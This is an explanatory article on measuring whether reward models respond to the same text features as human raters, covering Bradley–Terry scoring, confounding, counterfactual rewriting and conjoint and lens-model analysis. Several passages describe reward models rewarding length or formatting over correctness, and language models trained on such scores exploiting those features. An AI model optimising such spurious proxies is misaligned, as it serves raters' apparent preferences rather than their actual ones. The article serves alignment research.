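# Comparing the causes of human preference judgments with the causes of reward model scores

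## Reward models, human ratings and the reasons behind a preference

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. A higher score should mean that people like the response more. Training a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply, so chatbot developers collect a sample of human judgments and train a reward model to predict the rest. This is part of a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

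A reward model can predict human judgments well and still respond to different features of the text than people do. For example, raters may choose an answer because it is correct, while the model scores it highly because it is long. One way to check for this is to change only one feature of a response and measure how much that changes human judgments and the model's score. To understand this test, one needs to know how human choices are turned into scores and what it means for a feature to cause a preference.

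### From choices to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The method suits tasks that have no answer key. Lambert's example is comparing two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now often train the model on the result of that check instead, but *R-Align* (2026) still describes RLHF as indispensable in subjective domains.

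Developers train reward models on comparisons between responses. A rater, who may be a crowdworker, an expert or an ordinary user, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The chosen response may be better than the other without being good, and the record doesn't include the rater's reasons for choosing it.

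To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

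Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability. A score of 7 therefore means little by itself, and scores and human judgments have to be put on a common scale before they can be compared.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. For each pair in the data, training computes the loss

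loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two points. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Any feature that helps separate chosen from rejected responses will lower it, whether or not that feature influenced the raters' choices.

Developers then use the scores in two main ways, both described in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers update the language model itself to increase the average score of its responses, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Both procedures favor high-scoring responses, so they lead to texts that differ from the ones the raters saw.

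Like a reward model, an LLM judge evaluates responses, but it is a general language model that receives a written instruction to compare two responses and give a verdict, often with an explanation. The sample instruction that Lambert reprints includes a direction to disregard the responses' order and length. A reward model gets no such instructions, and its scores depend on what it inherited from its base model and learned from the training pairs. Generative reward models are hybrids that developers train to write a critique before the verdict.

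### Why agreement is weak evidence of shared reasons

The standard check on a reward model holds back some of the human comparisons during training and counts how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. This measures agreement about outcomes, but it may reveal little about the reasons behind them.

Suppose we have 100 ordinary pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect in each pair. Correct responses tend to include more working, so the correct response is also the longer one in 90 of the pairs. One judge always picks the correct response, and another always picks the longer one, regardless of content. They agree on 90 pairs. If the first judge represents the raters and the second represents a reward model, the model has a held-out accuracy of 90%, well above the 66% to 71% that most of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models reached on human preference data. Adding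 ten thousand more pairs of the same kind would not change this figure, and a different kind of pair is needed to distinguish the two judges.

| 100 pairs in which | Correctness judge picks | Length judge picks | They agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correct response is usually longer | the correct response | the correct response in 90 | 90 |
| both responses have the same length | the correct response | at random | about 50 |
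| the incorrect response is always longer | the correct response | the incorrect response | 0 |

Editing a single response would also distinguish the correctness judge from the length judge. Adding a hundred words of repetition to a correct answer would leave the correctness judge indifferent, but the length judge would always pick the longer version. Fixing an error without changing the word count would lead the correctness judge to pick the fixed version and leave the length judge indifferent.

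The ten disagreements are enough to identify the length judge in this tidy example, but real labels are much noisier. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), new participants judged pairs from a public preference dataset and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. A few patterned errors are easy to miss among that many random ones. Wu also flipped 10% of the training labels at random, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so accuracy is a poor way to detect even obvious damage to the data.

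The invented example has a close counterpart in practice. *RM-Bench* (2024) is a test set that presents correct and incorrect responses in several styles, from short and plain to long with headings and lists. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on a widely used set of preference pairs and ran it on this test. It picked the correct response 87.6% of the time when the correct response had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect response had the richer style. These scores fall between those of a judge of content alone, which would be the same on all three groups, and those of a judge of style alone, which would be 100%, 50% and 0%. An imbalance much milder than nine to one can produce such a model. *Patterning in Practice* notes that the longer response is chosen only 56% to 63% of the time across open preference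 datasets, and that training amplifies this lean.

The result does not show whether people would do any better. The benchmark treats the correct answer as the better one, but human raters may also prefer a wrong answer if it is well formatted. A reward model that relied on style exactly as much as its raters do would represent their preferences accurately, including their mistakes.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, removed that ambiguity by generating every preference from a fixed rule. They took responses with separate marks for truthfulness and for following instructions, and weighted the marks one quarter and three quarters respectively. They then trained reward models on datasets in which the two marks were correlated to varying degrees. The model trained with no correlation was 69.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kind, and the model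 trained with a correlation of 0.9 was 67.6% accurate. On pairs where the correlation ran the other way, their accuracy was 64.5% and 57.8%, a difference that was barely visible in ordinary held-out accuracy. The marks have a correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, from which the responses came, so substantial correlations do occur in practice.

Comparisons between reward models support the same conclusion. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each size, from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. The models' accuracy on held-out preferences was nearly identical, with a standard deviation below one point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same sixteen responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Near-ties could explain some of these differences, but models from other runs also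 gave a model's top response clearly lower scores than that model did.

The base model can affect which values a reward model favors, as well as which style. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". When reward models differ this much, at least one must base its scores on something other than the raters' reasons, however well each predicts the raters' choices.

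### Attributes, confounding and effects

An attribute is any describable feature of a response that can be present, absent or a matter of degree, such as hedging, list formatting or politeness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) explains why comparing the average scores of existing responses with and without an attribute gives a misleading measure of its influence. If negative reviews in a dataset also tend to have more typos, the gap between the averages mixes the influence of sentiment with the influence of typos, and it can be large even if sentiment has no influence. This is confounding, where something else varies along with the attribute and also affects the score.

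Suppose the length judge's score is the word count divided by 100, and correct answers average 180 words while incorrect ones average 120. Correct answers then score 0.6 higher on average, and an analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that the judge rewards correctness. But correcting an answer without changing its length would not change its score.

That second quantity is the one of interest. Reber and colleagues define it as the average treatment effect,

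E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

Here X is a prompt, Y(1) is a response with the attribute, Y(0) is the same response without it, R is the score, and E is an average over many prompts and responses. The average treatment effect is the average change in score when the attribute is added and everything else stays fixed. For the length judge, the average treatment effect of correctness is zero. The same definition applies to human raters if their judgments replace R. The effect is hard to measure in practice because a dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, and somebody has to write the other without changing anything else.

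Human judgments have a further source of confounding, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trace to who does the rating. If users write their own prompts and then judge the answers, medical experts will ask more specialised questions, get more technical answers, and perhaps also like technical answers more than other people do. Jargon would then look more popular than it is with the general public. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the link between who the raters are and which prompts they judge, but their tastes still differ.

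Because the effect is an average, it can also hide differences between raters. If half the raters like lists and half dislike them equally, the average effect of a list is zero, even though lists matter to all of them. Effects also depend on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which readers want more in a summary than in creative writing.

### Causal reasons and stated reasons

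When raters explain a choice, they give a stated reason, which may or may not be the causal reason. A causal reason is an attribute whose change would have changed the judgment, all else equal. Wu recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They cited differences in quality that did not exist.

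In Wu's experiment, fifty paid participants compared AI responses and then justified their choices. On one trial in five, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not notice in 91% of these trials, and one participant praised the substituted text as "specific and accurate". This shows that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, so a plausible reason is poor evidence of what caused a person's choice. The original choices may still have had good reasons.

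LLM judges also write explanations, and researchers have begun to compare these with human ones. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a request for advertisements within a limit of 100. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, picked the same response as a human expert. The expert gave four specific reasons, including that the losing response broke the limit. o3 checked the limit and matched three of the reasons. o3-mini matched none of them and instead credited the winner for its emoji and for a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters". *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three models gave a correct verdict with a flawed critique in 26% to 44% of cases.

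These comparisons are between stated reasons, and a model's explanation may be no better a guide to its verdict than a person's. An ordinary reward model outputs only a score, without an explanation. Causal reasons are the only kind an experimenter can measure in the same way for people and models, by editing the text and observing how the judgment changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this with people, reward models and LLM judges on the same edited pairs.

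The comparison tests whether the same changes to a text affect human choices and reward model scores in the same direction and by similar amounts. The amounts matter because a mismatch can distort what a language model learns, even when the direction is the same. If a numbered list makes raters slightly more likely to choose a response but makes the reward model nearly certain to favour it, a language model trained on that reward will write far more lists than people want.

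## Estimating the same effect on raters and on a model

To compare people's causal reasons with a reward model's, an experimenter has to measure each attribute effect twice on the same texts, once with human judgments and once with scores. The test could run as follows:

1. Choose the attributes and the prompts. Each attribute needs a definition that fixes the dose, such as "turn the main points into a bulleted list" or "add two hedging phrases". The prompts should come from the tasks on which developers will use the reward model, because an attribute that helps in one task can hurt in another.
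2. Make a counterfactual pair for each prompt, with one response that has the attribute and one that lacks it. A person or a language model can do the rewriting, and either may change other things by accident.
3. Assign versions to raters at random. If raters see both versions, randomise the order too, since a habit of picking the left-hand text would otherwise look like a taste for whatever stands on the left.
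4. Score exactly the same texts with the reward model. Keep a record of what the raters saw, because a rating page may display bullet points where the model receives asterisks.
5. Estimate the attribute effect on the raters and on the model, with an interval around each.
6. Convert both effects to a common scale and subtract the raters' effect from the model's. The result is the effect gap, which needs its own interval.

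Bootstrapping is a simple way to get the intervals. The analyst resamples the prompts, with repeats allowed, keeps each prompt's human choices and model scores together, and recomputes the gap. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The model's effect needs an interval even if the model always gives the same text the same score, because another sample of prompts would give a different average.

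Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to this procedure. For each attribute, they drew 100 counterfactual pairs at random, collected human preferences on them and scored the same texts with reward models. They report a skew rate (the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the attribute) and a miscalibration rate (the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the majority of raters).

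Neither the skew rate nor the miscalibration rate is an effect gap. Suppose the raters and the model each prefer the list in 60 of 100 pairs. Their skew rates match, but the miscalibration rate could be anything from 0 to 80%, depending on how many of those 60 pairs they share. When raters are evenly divided on a pair, the majority is close to random, so even an ideal model would look miscalibrated on about half of such pairs. The skew rate also ignores the size of each preference. If a list adds 0.1 to every score, the model prefers the list in 100% of pairs, but the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that only 52.5% of people would choose a response with a lead of 0.1.

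### Showing raters both versions or only one

The design that needs the fewest judgments shows the two versions side by side and asks which is better, because everything they share cancels out. But the edit is conspicuous when the texts are otherwise nearly identical. A rater who sees the same answer with and without an opening compliment is judging the compliment, and may object to it there but enjoy it in ordinary use. Another rater may base the choice on a list because nothing else differs.

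Survey researchers have also faced this problem. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers asked some Americans whether their country should admit more low-skilled immigrants, and others whether it should admit more high-skilled immigrants. Only the words "low" and "high" varied, so that wording must have caused any difference in the answers. But people may respond differently when a question draws attention to one attribute than when they have several to consider.

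Alternatively, each rater can see only one of the two versions and either give it a mark or compare it with a third response that stays the same for everyone. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a fixed response in this way to test reward models. It replaces the chosen response in a preference pair with a variant that differs only in surface features such as formatting or tone, and measures how far the score margin over the rejected response moves and whether the preference flips. In an equivalent task for raters, half could compare the plain version with the third response and half could compare the list version with it. The effect of the list would be the difference between the two groups in the share of raters who prefer the version they saw.

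A standard reward model scores each text separately, so the choice of design affects only the estimate for raters. Using a third response brings their task closer to ordinary preference data, in which the two responses differ in many ways at once, so it is the fairer standard for a model trained on such data. Running both designs on some of the prompts would show how much raters' judgments depend on the edit being conspicuous.

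The third-response design needs many more judgments, however. Take the side-by-side design first, with one choice for each pair. The share choosing the list has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.05, or about 10 percentage points either way. A result of 57% would then be compatible with a slight dislike of lists and with a strong liking for them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true departure of 5 points from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs

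n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 pairs.

The 1.96 limits false alarms and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. With 100 pairs, the test has that power only for departures of at least about 14 points, so it can find large mismatches but would usually miss subtle ones.

When each version is compared with a third response, the effect is the difference between two shares, each estimated from half of the choices. Detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,568 choices for each version, or 3,136 in total. The experiment needs to be even larger if the third response is much better or much worse than both versions, because the edit will rarely change anyone's choice.

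Adding raters to each pair reduces the margin of error less than adding pairs. Suppose three raters judge each of 100 pairs, and choices on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 choices carry about as much information as 214 independent ones, so the margin of error shrinks from 10 points with one rater per pair to about 7.

### Putting choices and scores on one scale

Raters produce a share, such as 60% for the list, while the model produces a difference in score, such as 1.0. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula connects them:

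r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the chance that people prefer A. The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice, which is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 1.10 at 75%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, under the assumptions discussed below, choice data can determine these differences but not the absolute rewards.

A reward model trained with this formula should in principle also produce differences in log-odds, but overfitting can stretch the scores, and a developer may rescale them afterwards. Held-out accuracy doesn't detect a change of scale, because multiplying every score by three leaves the winner of each pair unchanged. To recalibrate the scores, the analyst can have the same raters judge a set of ordinary pairs and find the slope a for which sigmoid(a × score difference) best fits their choices. If a is 0.8, a list that adds 1.0 to the score adds 0.8 in log-odds, which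 predicts that 69% of raters will choose the list. If 60% actually choose it, which is 0.41 in log-odds, the effect gap is 0.8 − 0.41 = 0.39 in log-odds, or 9 percentage points.

This slope depends on how well the scores predict the raters' judgments, as well as on the unit. Poor predictions lower the slope, which shrinks all the model's effects. Lists could therefore seem to have little effect on a weak model's scores simply because those scores are noisy.

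The analyst should also convert the model's score differences to probabilities prompt by prompt before averaging, because the human figure is a share pooled over prompts. Suppose a list adds 2 to the calibrated score on half the prompts and nothing on the rest. The average difference is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. But the model predicts 88% on half the prompts and 50% on the others, which averages to 69%.

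Standardising the effects avoids using the slope. The analyst divides the model's effect by the standard deviation of its scores on ordinary responses, and the effect on human ratings by the standard deviation of the ratings. But noise in the human ratings can by itself create a gap between the two standardised effects. If half the variance in the ratings is noise, their standard deviation is 1.41 times what it would be without noise. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations then shrinks to 0.35, even if lists affect the raters' opinions as much as they affect the model's scores.

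An exchange rate removes the scale by dividing one attribute's effect by another's. Here is an invented example:

| | Effect on raters (log-odds) | Effect on reward model (score points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a list | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Adding one factual error | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Errors that one list offsets | 0.125 | 0.5 |

One error would cancel the benefit of eight lists with the raters, but only two with the model. Multiplying the model's scores by ten would turn 0.6 and 1.2 into 6 and 12, and the exchange rate would still be 0.5. In general, if the score is a × u + b, where u is the model's evaluation in some natural unit, an edit that changes u by t changes the score by a × t. Subtracting the scores removes b, and dividing the two effects removes a. The ratio also stays the same if noise pulls all the raters' log-odds towards zero in the same proportion.

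When the model's exchange rate differs from the raters', either effect could be responsible. The model in the table may give too much weight to lists, too little to accuracy, or both. The ratio is also unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so the reference attribute should be one that strongly affects both the raters and the model.

Describing an effect as "eight lists' worth" also assumes that effects add up, which they may not. A second list may add nothing, and a third error may matter less than the first because the reader has already lost trust. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that fitting a linear formula to more complex preferences can make the less important of two criteria look like the more important one when some combinations are much more common in the data than others. It also cites a study of priorities for kidney transplants in which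 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. The paper's method assumes only that a higher mark on a criterion never lowers the overall evaluation. This suits criteria such as soundness, but not length or politeness, which a response can have too much of. For such attributes, it's safer to state the exchange rate for a particular dose, such as one list against one error, and to test other doses separately.

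### When a difference in choices is a causal effect

Most preference data come from ordinary use rather than experiments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions under which researchers could still infer from such data what people would have chosen if they had seen different texts.

Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the rater would make if shown the recorded prompt and two responses. It would fail if, for example, the rater's screen cut a response short but the database paired the choice with the full response.

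Unconfoundedness means that the texts a rater receives are unrelated to how that rater would judge them. Random assignment ensures this, but letting users write their own prompts can break it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of confounding on a public dataset with two parts, one judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, each with its own kind of prompt. An extended version of the data also has artificial labels for each part under the other objective. They trained reward models that received the rater's objective along with the text, and varied how often the objective matched the usual kind of prompt. When objective and prompt type were unrelated in training, their simplest model was 60.9% accurate on the usual combinations and 60.0% accurate on the unusual ones. When they always matched, accuracy was 64.1% on the usual combinations but 54.9% on the unusual ones.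 Confounding therefore raised accuracy on the usual combinations, which is the figure a developer would normally see. Two more complex architectures did better than the simplest model when the match was imperfect, but when it was perfect they did no better on the unusual combinations.

Positivity means that every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing. No dataset of free text can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace this condition with two weaker ones. Latent sufficiency means that people's evaluations depend on the text only through a limited set of underlying features. Latent positivity means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. If both hold, past judgments of responses with the same features can stand in for judgments of a new response. But some combinations are rare, since complete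 answers are seldom brief and answers on professional topics are seldom informal.

Their UltraFeedback experiment measures the harm from such rarity, using a fixed rule for weighing truthfulness against following instructions. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, but the sets varied in how strongly the difference in truthfulness marks within a pair correlated with the difference in instruction-following marks. The shifted test contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

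| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The larger fall on shifted pairs comes from a shortage of informative examples. If one response is both more truthful and better at following instructions, it wins whatever the weights are, so the pair can't help a model learn them. If marks are normally distributed, the two criteria favour different responses in a fraction 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs, where ρ is the correlation. This fraction is 50% when ρ is 0 and 14% when ρ is 0.9, so about 2,150 of 15,000 pairs would be informative instead of 7,500. With unlimited data, a model could still learn the right weights.

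Counterfactual pairs, in which two responses differ in one feature, supply the missing cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomised experiments the gold standard and recommend collecting judgments on such pairs. If each edit changes only the intended attribute, the experiment can estimate an average effect over the prompts it uses without a complete list of the features people care about.

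### Changing several attributes at once

Testing one attribute at a time is slow, and it makes each edit conspicuous. A factorial design varies several attributes independently. With four attributes that are either present or absent, each response has 16 versions, and a rater compares two of them drawn at random. The two versions differ in two attributes on average, so on most trials no single edit stands out.

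Market researchers call this conjoint analysis. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 1964 paper by Luce and Tukey as early methodological work and credit Green and Rao with introducing the technique in 1971. Hainmueller and colleagues then connected it to the modern theory of causal inference. In one of their experiments, 311 people each chose between six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. The candidates varied at random in eight attributes, including religion, income, profession and military service.

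They summarise each attribute with an average marginal component effect (AMCE). The AMCE of wealth is the chance that a rich candidate beats a particular opponent minus the chance that an otherwise identical poor candidate beats the same opponent, averaged over every combination of the other attributes and every opponent. Randomisation makes it unnecessary to observe all these contests. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, the AMCE equals the difference in mean outcomes between profiles with the attribute and profiles without it. If raters choose 54% of the versions with a list and 46% of those without, the AMCE of a list is 8 percentage points.

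Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the AMCE to pairs of AI responses. Their version is the chance that a response with a given attribute beats an otherwise identical response without it. An attribute with no effect therefore has a value of 50%, instead of zero as in the standard AMCE.

Hainmueller and colleagues assume that earlier comparisons don't affect later ones, that the order of the two options doesn't matter, and that the attributes are assigned at random. The first assumption could fail because a rater who has just caught a factual error may look harder for errors in the next pair. The experimenter can test it by comparing first choices with later ones, and can test the second by comparing left-hand options with right-hand ones. The experimenter controls the randomisation, but has to exclude combinations that make no sense. In their study of attitudes to immigrants, Hainmueller and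 colleagues excluded profiles of doctors without a college education, and a study of AI responses would have to exclude one-sentence answers with six headings.

The AMCE depends on the mixture of other attributes in the experiment. Suppose a list makes long answers 12 points more likely to win and short answers 4 points less likely. The AMCE is 4 points if half the answers are long, and about 10 if nine in ten are. An effect gap could therefore come entirely from testing raters on one mixture and the model on another. Averages can also hide strong effects. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that a narrow interval around zero shows only that an attribute's average effect is weak, since the attribute may help in some combinations and hurt in others. To address this, the experimenter can estimate the gap separately for long and short answers,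 or for other groups they have reason to expect will differ, but this requires a larger sample.

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses conjoint methods to compare people with language models on stories about causation and morality. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tests whether simulated participants can replace human ones. For a reward model, the analyst would convert calibrated score differences into choice probabilities, then compute the AMCE as for the raters.

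### Splitting overall agreement into its parts

Psychologists had to compare two judges' reasons long before reward models existed. Their main tool is the lens model. People can't observe some qualities directly and have to infer them from visible cues, which act like a lens. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the model's history. Fritz Heider suggested the analogy, and Egon Brunswik developed it in his work on visual perception, including a 1952 book. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to ten clinical psychologists who estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses it to study human ratings of AI responses.

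The lens model equation dates from 1964. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give a version for two judges, which for a group of human raters (h) and a reward model (m) becomes

r = G × Rh × Rm + C × √(1 − Rh²) × √(1 − Rm²).

To use it, the analyst fits one linear regression that predicts the human judgments from the measured attributes, and another that predicts the model's scores from the same attributes. The terms are then:

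- r is the correlation between the human judgments and the model's scores, or their overall agreement.
- Rh is the correlation between the human judgments and the regression's predictions of them. It is low if raters are inconsistent or respond to things that the regression omits.
- Rm is the corresponding correlation for the reward model.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It equals 1 if both regressions weight the attributes in the same proportions.
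- C is the correlation between the parts of the judgments and scores that the regressions fail to predict. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain that C can differ from zero if the regressions omit an attribute or if an attribute has a non-linear effect.

Suppose Rh is 0.6 and Rm is 0.9. If the raters and the model weight the measured attributes identically and share nothing else, then G = 1, C = 0 and r = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Now suppose they weight the attributes differently but both respond to something outside the regressions, such as humour. With G = 0.8 and C = 0.31, the measured attributes contribute 0.43 and the rest contributes 0.11, so r is again 0.54 and we can't tell the two cases apart from overall agreement alone.

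A correlation of 0.54 is the most that any model with these values of Rh and Rm could achieve when C is zero, even though it may look poor. Dhami and Olsson call it false disagreement when judges share principles but apply them inconsistently, and false agreement when they reach the same verdicts despite different principles. A G of 0.8 would not be unusual. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean G of 0.81 across 259 judgment tasks, although they compared people's judgments with true outcomes, such as IQ scores, rather than with another judge's judgments.

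G can be misleadingly high when attributes are correlated in the data. For the correctness judge and the length judge, G is the correlation between correctness and length. Dhami and Olsson report a 1975 experiment in which pairs of people agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though their policies had converged less. A factorial design removes this problem by making the attributes independent, so G would be zero for the correctness and length judges.

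Even when attributes are independent, G can be high although the model and the raters weigh a minor attribute differently. If the effects in the exchange-rate table are used as regression weights, and half the texts contain a list and half contain an error, G is 0.94, even though a list offsets four times as much error for the model as for the raters. Errors affect both so strongly that they dominate the correlation. To tell whether the model overvalues lists, one needs the effect gap or the exchange rate for lists.

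## Changing one attribute of a text and nothing else

The accuracy of an effect gap depends on the counterfactual pairs used to measure it. If the version with a list is also better written, the experiment measures the combined effect of lists and better writing. A survey researcher can swap "low" for "high" in a question, but hedging or politeness is spread throughout a response, so someone has to rewrite the whole response to change it.

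Researchers often use a language model to change one attribute of a text. Reber and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a response, such as its sentiment or length, but it often changed others too. When it rewrote film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, it also corrected their spelling. When it made an answer about a criminal justice degree more negative, it turned a list of what the degree can do into a list of what it can't do. The answer's reward model score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, and we can't tell how much of the fall came from the tone and how much from the changed facts. Other texts don't have the attribute at all, such as a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size, whose rewrite included the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

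Other changes are harder to spot. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase sentences reporting scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed from the source in how much certainty they expressed. Across the paper's scientific tasks, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. An experimenter who asks such a model to add a list to an answer may therefore also make the answer more confident.

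### Intended, perceived and isolated attributes

An instruction to write politely determines what the writer intends, but raters respond to what they perceive. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, define a separate effect for each. The effect of intent is the average change in the outcome if we tell writers to use a linguistic property, such as politeness. The effect of perception is the average change if readers perceive the property and everything else they perceive stays the same. Pryzant and colleagues have to assume that readers perceive the property exactly when writers intend it, which makes the two effects equal.

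In a rewriting experiment, the instruction to the rewriter determines which attribute a text is meant to have, but readers may not perceive it. Suppose readers notice no hedging in 10% of the hedged versions and notice some in 10% of the plain versions. If only perceived hedging affects their choices, the measured effect will be 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 80% of the true effect of perceived hedging. Pryzant and colleagues prove a similar result for attribute labels that come from a classifier. Errors in the labels shrink the estimated effect but don't reverse it, as long as the classifier does better than chance and the effect has the same sign in every text. A reward model that reacts to every "perhaps" could therefore show a larger effect than raters who overlook some of them, even if both penalise the hedging they detect equally.

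*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) distinguishes an attribute's natural effect from its isolated effect. The natural effect includes the effects of other features that usually come with the attribute. If texts with factual errors also tend to be inflammatory, the natural effect of errors includes some of the effect of inflammatory language. The isolated effect averages over the same mixture of other features whether the attribute is present or absent. An effect gap should compare isolated effects, since otherwise inflammatory language might be the cause of a gap attributed to errors.

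To estimate an isolated effect from existing texts, an analyst has to describe the rest of each text in numbers and adjust for them. If the description leaves out a confounder, such as length, the estimate will include that confounder's effect, an error called omitted-variable bias. Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, using simulated counts of "helpful" votes that depended on ten categories of words. Their estimates moved closer to the true effects as they adjusted for more of the other categories, from two to nine.

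A fuller description can create a different problem. The analyst needs to compare texts that differ in the attribute but are otherwise alike, and a detailed description will usually record the attribute too. The texts with hedging then look unlike all the texts without it, so there are no similar texts to compare. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proves a limit on how many texts remain usable. If the best possible classifier that guesses the attribute from the description is wrong on 1% of texts, then at most 10% of texts can have a predicted probability between 10% and 90% of having the attribute. In simulations based on news articles, an average of 99.98% of documents fell outside that range. Deleting the words that define the attribute before building the description reduced this to 1.7%.

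Neubrander and colleagues also studied hedging in 8,000 complaints about financial companies. Hedged complaints were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get a timely response. After adjustment with the hedging words masked, they were 0.6 points less likely, with an interval from 3.5 points less likely to 2.3 more likely. With the earlier method of Pryzant and colleagues, they were 2.2 points less likely and the interval excluded zero, so whether hedging appeared to matter depended on the choice of description.

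Rewriting requires no description, because each text is compared with another version of itself. The remaining danger is rewrite error, meaning any change the rewriter makes besides the intended one.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept that rewrites contain errors, and their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), is meant to put the same errors on both sides of the comparison. Let R(y) be the score of response y to its prompt, Re(y, 1) the response rewritten to have the attribute, and Re(y, 0) the response rewritten to lack it.

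The naive estimator is the simple gap in average score between existing responses with and without the attribute, confounding included. The other two estimators calculate a difference for each response:

| Estimator | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

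The single-rewrite estimator compares an original with a rewrite. The double-rewrite estimator, which RATE uses, compares two rewrites and ignores the original's score. The full procedure is:

1. Label each response according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Rewrite the response to the opposite state, then rewrite the result back.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
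4. Average the differences over the responses that originally had the attribute. This estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT).
5. Average the differences over the responses that originally lacked it. This estimates the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU).
6. Combine the two averages, weighting each by its number of responses, to estimate the average treatment effect (ATE).

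Reber and colleagues wanted to know whether starting with a vowel affects a text's score. One of their examples is a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite starts with "Great" but also corrects the typos, and it scores −5.6. A second rewrite, made from the first, starts with "It" again but keeps the correct spelling, and it also scores −5.6.

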